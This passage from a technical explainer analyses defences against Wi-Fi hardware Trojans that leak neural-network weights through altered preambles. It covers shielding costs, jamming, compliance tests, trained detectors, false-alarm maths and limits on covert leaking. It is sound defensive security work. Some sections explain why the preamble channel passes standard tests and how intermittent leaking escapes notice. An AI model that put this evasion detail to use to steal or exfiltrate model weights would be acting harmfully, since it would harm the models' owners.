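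These standards cover unintentional emissions. A certified computer with an approved radio could still leak weights through the preambles of its Wi-Fi transmissions, unless the building also bans wireless devices, as secure facilities often do.

Adding electromagnetic noise is an alternative to blocking the signal, and Xiao and colleagues suggest it as a defence against ModelSpy. In one of their tests, noise from a busy Wi-Fi router 1 metre from the GPU reduced ModelSpy's accuracy for layers from 97.1% to 88.4%, but at 2 metres the accuracy was still 96.6%. A purpose-built jammer would do better, but it would have to cover a wide band from 5 to 6 GHz and would disrupt Wi-Fi there. Many countries also prohibit jamming.

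An attacker can also average out random noise, as they can with dithering, by combining recordings. A GPU that runs the same network thousands of times a day provides thousands of recordings. Noise used against the preamble channel would have to reach the eavesdropper without reaching the router, which is difficult if the owner doesn't know where the eavesdropper is.

Xiao and colleagues also suggest running dummy networks on the GPU alongside the real one, so that their patterns overlap. They warn that this can make the real network run much slower. If every real calculation came with a dummy of the same size, the GPU would do about twice as much work.

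### What shielding costs and who recommends it

Public prices for shielded rooms and data centres are scarce. According to an old paper from the security training company SANS, TEMPEST certification is "extremely expensive" for private companies, which led to a cheaper and somewhat less secure standard called ZONE. Lowering a device's transmit power costs nothing if its settings allow it, and an attenuator is a small, simple part. A fully shielded room needs continuous metal on every side, special doors, vents, and a filter for each power line. Retrofitting one is likely to be harder than including it in a new building, because every existing pipe and cable is a possible leak.

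Cooling needs planning but doesn't rule out a shield. The airflow needed to remove heat at a rate *P* is

$$\text{airflow} = \frac{P}{\rho\, c\, \Delta T}$$

where *ρ* is the density of air, *c* is its heat capacity and *ΔT* is how much the air warms up. A 10-kilowatt rack whose air warms by 15 °C needs about 0.55 cubic metres per second. At 2.5 metres per second, that requires 0.22 square metres of open vent for the incoming air and the same again for the outgoing air. Honeycomb vents resist the flow somewhat, so the fans have to work harder. Liquid cooling needs much smaller openings, but each pipe has to pass through the shield without carrying a signal out.

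Official advice on protecting model weights includes little about radio emissions so far. NIST's draft *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026) covers the computing environment and leaves buildings and physical infrastructure to a separate initiative. According to the Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI*, current data-centre standards rarely recommend sufficient control of emissions except for classified work. *Electromagnetic Security*, a white paper from the supplier APC Technology, finds the same gap in Europe. The international security standard ISO 27001 leaves the decision on controlling emissions to each organisation's risk assessment, and the EU's NIS2 directive doesn't specifically mention radio shielding.

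Think tanks have recommended further measures. IAPS's *Accelerating AI Data Center Security* recommends that governments fund research on hardening AI chips against side-channel attacks. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* proposes isolated facilities with strict partitions, one-way data links and tightly restricted physical access. RAND considers these facilities feasible with existing technology, but recommends them mainly for national security, emergency response and pilot projects because they are so restrictive to use. All of this advice is for data centres, not for small wireless devices.

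## Detecting hidden data in received signals

A device's owner can look for frames altered to carry hidden data, because those frames also reach the intended receiver, which is usually the owner's own router. Each altered frame leaks its byte even if it is detected, but the attacker needs about 22 million of them to copy MobileNetV3-Large. An owner who notices the leak within a minute and disconnects the device therefore loses very little of the model.

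Researchers have tested detectors on the preamble channel that the weight theft uses, so the evidence is more direct for this defence than for most others. However, neither Barbaza and colleagues nor the detectors' developers report testing one on a device that was leaking a model.

### What compliance tests measure

Manufacturers test their radios against the Wi-Fi standard, and some of these tests could reveal hidden data. An error-rate test counts the wrong bits at the receiver. A spectral mask test checks that the transmitter's power stays below a limit at each frequency, which protects neighbouring channels. A constellation test examines the payload's signal points, the combinations of amplitude and phase that stand for bits. If *s* is the ideal position of a point and *r* is the measured one, the error vector magnitude is

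$$\text{EVM} = \sqrt{\frac{\text{average of } |r-s|^2}{\text{average of } |s|^2}}$$

Other checks compare one part of a frame with another, or track a property of the signal over time. The table shows which check exposes each known channel, according to the review by Abdelazim and colleagues.

| Where the Trojan hides data | What exposes it |
|---|---|
| Small displacements of the payload's signal points | Constellation error |
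| Phase of the short training field | A plot of the preamble's signal points |
| Small frequency shifts in the payload | Tracking the frequency over time |
| Extra subcarriers | Comparing their number with the control information |
| The repeated section that separates payload symbols | Comparing it with the part of the symbol it should copy |
| A weak signal spread over many frequencies | Spectrum analysis |
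| Error-correcting code | Noise profiling |
| Strength of the whole signal | Adaptive channel estimation, and sometimes fingerprinting |
| Time between frames | Nothing yet; it evades statistical tests for timing channels |
| Amplitudes in the short training field, lowered by less than 15% | Only a neural network |

The last row describes the channel used to steal the weights. It passes the error-rate test because the payload decodes as usual. It passes the spectral mask test because the mask sets upper limits and the Trojan only lowers amplitudes. It passes the constellation test only because that test measures just the payload. The Trojan makes the amplitudes in the preamble's short training field vary by about 7%, and the standard allows an error of at most 5.6% at 54 megabits per second, so the preamble would fail if this limit applied to it.

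The Trojan is also hard to detect by fingerprinting a device's total transmitted power. It removes about 9% of the energy in the short training field, but that field lasts only 8 of a full frame's 244 microseconds, so the frame loses about 0.3% of its energy.

### Adaptive channel estimation and noise profiling

When a signal arrives weaker than expected, it may have passed through a wall, or a Trojan may have lowered it. An ordinary receiver can't tell the difference. If *x* is the known training signal, *h* the effect of the path through the air and *n* the noise, a clean device and a compromised one produce

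$$y = hx + n \qquad \text{and} \qquad y = hTx + n$$

where *T* is the Trojan's change. The receiver estimates *h* and *T* together and corrects for both, which removes the evidence.

*Amplitude-Modulating Analog/RF Hardware Trojans in Wireless Networks* (Subramani, Helal and colleagues, 2020) introduces adaptive channel estimation to detect Trojans that change the strength of the whole signal. The signal's path also affects its strength, but indoors the path usually changes slowly compared with the length of a frame, while the Trojan's effect changes with the leaked bits. The receiver first averages successive channel estimates to remove noise, restarting the average whenever a new estimate differs by more than noise would explain. It then takes a longer average to find the path's effect and removes that too. The remainder should be nearly uniform for a clean device, whereas for a compromised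 device it jumps between levels as the leaked bit changes.

Subramani and colleagues built two such Trojans. One switched between two resistors at the input of the power amplifier, which lowered the transmitted power by 5% for one value of the bit. The other changed the setting of a programmable amplifier. Both passed the spectral mask test, and the intended receiver needed at most 0.4 dB more signal to keep its packet error rate at 1%. The researchers report that their detection method works over the air and despite interference. The defender doesn't need to know how the Trojan works, but the radio path must change slowly, so the method suits a fixed camera better than a device on a vehicle.

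The Trojans leaked only 2.5 or 5 bits per second. At the higher rate, leaking the weights of MobileNetV3-Large would take more than 13 months. The preamble channel is thousands of times faster. Adaptive channel estimation misses it because the method examines the long training field, while the weight-stealing Trojan alters only the short one.

Noise profiling targets a Trojan that replaces some of the bits in the error-correcting code. Error correction often gives more protection than the connection needs, and the Trojan uses the surplus, according to the abstract of an early paper on this Trojan listed by the research network CPS-VO. The receiver repairs the replaced bits as if noise had caused the errors. To expose the Trojan, a defender records how the noise is distributed and looks for a regular component that random noise wouldn't contain. The preamble channel adds no errors to the payload,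 so this method can't detect it either.

### Reading the preamble as the eavesdropper does

The hidden bits are still easy to read. A monitor can divide each subcarrier's strength in the short training field by its strength in the long one, which cancels the effect of the path through the air. On a clean device, this ratio is the same for all twelve subcarriers. On a compromised one, the ratio for the eight subcarriers that carry hidden data averages about 7.5% lower than for the other four, if about half of the weights' bits are ones. Judging by the eavesdropper's error rate at 20 dB, noise disturbs a single reading by about 2.4%. Averaging 100 frames would reduce that to about 0.24%, making the difference clear. This check is untested, but it uses the same kind of measurement that the eavesdropper uses to steal the weights.

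Barbaza and colleagues dismiss the idea of giving the defender a receiver like the eavesdropper's, because designing and manufacturing one is beyond the defender's means. That seems too pessimistic. Their own eavesdropper was a programmable radio board that anybody can buy, running a modified open-source Wi-Fi design. A company with a radio engineer could set this up, though a household couldn't. Díaz-Rizo and colleagues object only that the necessary signal processing is too demanding for ordinary receivers to run all the time, a problem that occasional checks avoid.

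The second objection by Barbaza and colleagues is stronger: an attacker could use a new channel, and the defender wouldn't know where to look.

### A neural network that examines raw samples

A neural network can look for several covert channels at once. *Covert Communication Channels Based On Hardware Trojans* (Díaz Rizo, Abdelazim and colleagues, 2024) introduced a public dataset for training such detectors and a first detector. Abdelazim and colleagues then made the detector smaller and built a circuit to run it.

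The detector takes the received signal before the receiver has processed it. A converter turns the radio wave into pairs of numbers called I/Q samples, which record its amplitude and phase. Each frame in the dataset has 640 pairs. At Wi-Fi's basic sampling rate, they last 32 microseconds, long enough for the preamble, the control information and three short blocks of payload. The detector treats each frame as an image two pixels high and 640 wide, and slides small filters along it to find telltale patterns.

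The dataset contains clean frames and frames from four Trojans. For each of these five classes, it has two recordings of 2,000 frames at each of eight SNR levels, from 1 to 29 dB. The table gives the SNR at which the detector recognises each Trojan with more than 90% accuracy. It also gives the SNR at which each channel's inventors report that an eavesdropper can read the hidden data with few or no errors.

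| Trojan | Change to the signal | Detector needs | Eavesdropper needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preamble amplitude (the weight-theft channel) | Lowers up to eight subcarriers by 10% | 11 dB | 24 dB |
| Preamble phase | Rotates all the subcarriers by one of 256 angles | 1 dB | 35 dB |
| Payload signal points | Displaces five points in each block | 14 dB | 24 dB |
| Strength of the whole signal | Lowers it by 20% | 15.5 dB | 30 dB |

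Abdelazim and colleagues cut the original network from 184,265 parameters to 36,851 by adding a small trainable stage that condenses each row of 640 samples to 128. The smaller network distinguished clean frames from altered ones with an average accuracy of 90.28% across all SNR levels, compared with 90.9% for the original. It identified the correct class in 86.5% of cases, compared with 88.26% for the original. At SNRs above 20 dB, where Wi-Fi works well, its accuracy was over 97% on both tasks.

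Accuracy above 20 dB was over 92% for the preamble amplitude channel. The weight theft reduces the amplitude by 15%, compared with 10% in the dataset, so it should be easier to detect.

These averages are less impressive than they look. The dataset has four altered frames for every clean one. If the test frames had the same mix, a program that labelled every frame "altered" would be right 80% of the time.

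| Detector | Parameters | Average accuracy, clean or altered |
|---|---|---|
| One-class classifier | Not given | 66.4% |
| Support vector machine (a simpler classifier) | Not given | 77.4% |
| Always answering "altered" | None | 80% |
| Fully connected network | 406,541 | 88.7% |
| Smaller convolutional network | 36,851 | 90.28% |
| Original convolutional network | 184,265 | 90.9% |
| Recurrent network | 451,200 | 91.1% |

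The best networks scored a little over 81% at 1 dB, where they may have learned almost nothing useful. Only the results above 20 dB are meaningful.

A detector at the router can perform poorly even when an eavesdropper elsewhere can read the hidden data. For example, a camera's signal might reach the router through two walls at an SNR of 13 dB, but reach an eavesdropper in the next room at 30 dB. At 13 dB, the smaller network misclassified about 25% of clean frames as altered. Abdelazim and colleagues argue that poor results at low SNR don't matter much because the eavesdropper can't read the data there either, but this holds only if the eavesdropper's SNR is also low.

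*A Heterogeneous Neural Network Accelerator for End-to-End Multitask RF Signal Recognition* (Song, Stratigopoulos and Aboushady, 2026) tested more networks on the same dataset. The two best, both designed for recognising images on small devices, averaged 95.2%, but each has more than a million parameters. The paper's own network has 29,078 parameters and reached 90.1%. It needs about 354,000 multiplications per frame, whereas the tailored check of the preamble needs about 200 on top of what a receiver already does. The neural network therefore makes sense only if it also detects channels other than this one.

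### Why the detector belongs in the intended receiver

An attacker could tamper with a detector inside the transmitting device, as with other on-chip detectors. Abdelazim and colleagues considered sending the samples to the cloud instead. Each of their frames contains 1,280 numbers of 12 bits each, so sending 3,500 frames per second would require about 54 megabits per second, as much as the Wi-Fi link can carry. Cloud analysis also delays the alarm and gives a third party a record of the owner's transmissions.

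They therefore put the detector in the intended receiver and connect it directly to the converter, so that it gets the short training field before the receiver discards it. The detector runs in parallel with normal reception, so it doesn't slow the connection.

The prototype, on a programmable chip, uses 810 milliwatts and processes 67 million samples per second, over three times Wi-Fi's basic sampling rate. Running it all year would take about 7 kilowatt-hours, which is trivial for a plugged-in router but too much for most battery-powered receivers. A custom chip would probably use less. The bigger obstacle is that somebody has to build the detector into new router chips, because ordinary routers don't normally make their raw samples available. The router also has to be trustworthy, so the detector is useless if the camera's dishonest manufacturer supplies the router too.

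The published Trojan never stops leaking, so a spot check can detect it and a detector that runs all the time is unnecessary. The owner could load a dummy model with random weights, record a minute of transmissions with a programmable radio, analyse them on an ordinary computer, and install the valuable model only if the frames look clean. A Trojan that waits for a trigger would pass this check, and Barbaza and colleagues note that an attacker could build one.

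### One board, one cable and eleven bytes

Abdelazim and colleagues describe their method as a generic solution that can catch even unknown variants. Their experiments don't establish this.

All the frames came from a single radio board, with a cable connecting its transmitter to its receiver. (Song and colleagues call the recordings over-the-air, which contradicts the dataset makers' description.) A cable has none of the echoes of a real room, which weaken some subcarriers more than others, much as the Trojan does. Every radio also has small imperfections, and a detector trained on only one board may mistake another board's imperfections for hidden data.

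Another weakness is that the hidden message was only 11 bytes long and repeated continuously. The preamble channels leak one byte per frame, so the detector was tested on at most 11 of the 256 possible preambles. Real weights would produce all 256, including some that are much harder to recognise. A byte with a single 1 lowers only one subcarrier, and a byte of zeros leaves the preamble exactly as the standard prescribes. A model with many zero weights would therefore leak partly through frames that no detector can flag.

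The detector was also trained on examples of the same four Trojans used to test it. Barbaza and colleagues warn that its answers will become unreliable or misleading if an attacker uses a channel that isn't in the dataset. This is a disagreement within one laboratory, and the pessimistic view has better support. The one detector trained only on clean frames, with no examples of the Trojans, averaged 66.4% and never exceeded 75%. However, it was a fairly simple one-class classifier and worked on a condensed version of the samples that may have lost the Trojans' small changes, so a better method might do well.

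The claim that the network can detect unknown variants would be easy to test because the data are public. Researchers could train the network on three of the Trojans and test it on the fourth, then repeat this with each Trojan left out in turn. A good score would support the claim. Recordings from a second board and from across a room would test whether the method also works on other hardware and at a distance.

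### A hundred false alarms a second

Abdelazim and colleagues propose that the receiver stop communicating as soon as it detects a covert channel. Suppose the detector wrongly flags 3% of clean frames. This is an assumption, though a plausible one: an overall accuracy of 97% on the dataset's mix could go with a false-alarm rate anywhere from 0% to 15%. A clean device that sends 3,500 frames per second would then set off

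$$0.03 \times 3{,}500 = 105$$

false alarms every second, or about 9 million a day. Nobody could use a connection that stopped at every alarm.

The remedy is to judge frames in groups. The receiver could raise the alarm only if the detector flags more than half of the frames in a group. The eavesdropper's majority-vote formula applies here too, with *f* as the false-alarm rate, and gives these results if the errors are independent:

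| Frames per group | Time to collect | False alarms from a clean device |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.3 milliseconds | 105 per second |
| 5 | 1.4 milliseconds | 11 per minute |
| 11 | 3 milliseconds | 8 per day |
| 21 | 6 milliseconds | 1 in 40 years |

Grouping frames hardly weakens detection of a constant leak. If the detector flags 92% of altered frames, testing them in groups of 21 misses the Trojan in about one group in seven million. The Trojan leaks only 21 bytes of a 22-megabyte model in each group. A defender protecting weights can therefore collect thousands of frames before acting, whereas a defender protecting an encryption key would lose all of it in 32 frames.

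Real errors are unlikely to be independent, though. Abdelazim and colleagues noticed that all the frames in one long recording shared similar imperfections, which is why they also assembled recordings from ten shorter sessions. If the correlation between any two frames' errors is *ρ*, then *N* frames are worth roughly

$$N_{\text{eff}} = \frac{N}{1+(N-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. With a correlation of 0.1, 21 frames are worth seven, and even a million are worth no more than ten. In the worst case, the 3% consists of devices that the detector flags every time because of some harmless quirk. A company with 1,000 clean cameras would then have 30 under permanent suspicion, however long it listened. Recording at different times, from different positions and with a second receiver would help, because it makes the errors less alike.

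Intermittent leaks cause more trouble. If a Trojan alters a share *q* of the frames, and the detector flags a share *d* of the altered ones, the overall alarm rate is

$$qd + (1-q)f$$

If the Trojan alters one frame in 100, on a schedule that the eavesdropper knows, then with *d* at 97% and *f* at 3% the alarm rate rises from 3% to 3.94%. In principle, about 14,000 frames are enough to tell these rates apart, and collecting them takes four seconds. But the owner would have to know the device's normal alarm rate to within half a percentage point, and that rate depends heavily on the SNR. Closing a door between the camera and the router could change it by more than the Trojan does. Altering so few frames also slows the theft, so copying MobileNetV3-Large at full speed would take eight days instead of two hours.

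### The limits of hiding

Farahnak-Ghazani and Nosratinia analyse this trade-off mathematically. In their model, a Trojan that leaks faster has to change the signal more, which damages the legitimate connection and makes the Trojan easier to detect.

One of their examples is a transmitter that diverts a share *α* of its power to the hidden message. If *P* is the signal power and *σ²* the noise power at the intended receiver, the chance of missing the Trojan after *n* symbols shrinks roughly as *e* to the power −*nE*, where

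$$E = \frac{1}{2}\left[\frac{2(1-\sqrt{1-\alpha})P}{\sigma^2} - \ln\left(1+\frac{\alpha P}{\sigma^2}\right)\right]$$

The table shows the results for their values of *P* = 15 and *σ²* = 5, assuming the eavesdropper has the same noise. The Trojan counts as detected once the chance of missing it has fallen to about one in a million.

| Power diverted | Leak, bits per symbol | Legitimate data, bits per symbol | Symbols until detection | Bits leaked by then |
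|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1.000 | – | 0 |
| 0.1% | 0.002 | 0.998 | 5.3 million | 11,400 |
| 1% | 0.021 | 0.979 | 53,000 | 1,140 |
| 10% | 0.189 | 0.811 | 610 | 115 |

A Trojan that diverts a tenth as much power leaks data about a tenth as fast, but the evidence against it builds up only a hundredth as fast, so it gets ten times as much data out before detection. By the same formulas, a Trojan would need more than 10¹⁵ symbols to send all 175 million bits of MobileNetV3-Large before detection, which would take over a year and a half of continuous transmission in Wi-Fi's basic format.

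The preamble channel partly avoids this trade-off, because a reduction of up to 15% does not measurably degrade the connection. But a monitor that examines the short training field can still detect the pattern.

The figures in the table also assume an ideal defender, who knows the exact statistics of both clean and altered signals and can test which better explains the received signal. A defender who knows only the clean channel has to test whether the signal looks unusual, for example by measuring the average error and raising an alarm if it falls outside the normal range. Farahnak-Ghazani and Nosratinia find that the two approaches do equally well when the Trojan simply flips bits, because both then amount to counting errors. When the Trojan adds a faint signal of its own, the ideal defender can miss it less often at the same false-alarm rate. A network trained on known Trojans differs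 from a one-class classifier in the same way, because only the former has information about altered signals.

In practice, the defender has to estimate the clean channel from signals that the suspect device sends. *Pilot-Attacks Can Enable Positive-Rate Covert Communications of Wireless Hardware Trojans* (Bakirtas, Bloch and Erkip, 2024) proves that a Trojan able to corrupt this estimate slightly can keep leaking data at a steady rate without being reliably detected.
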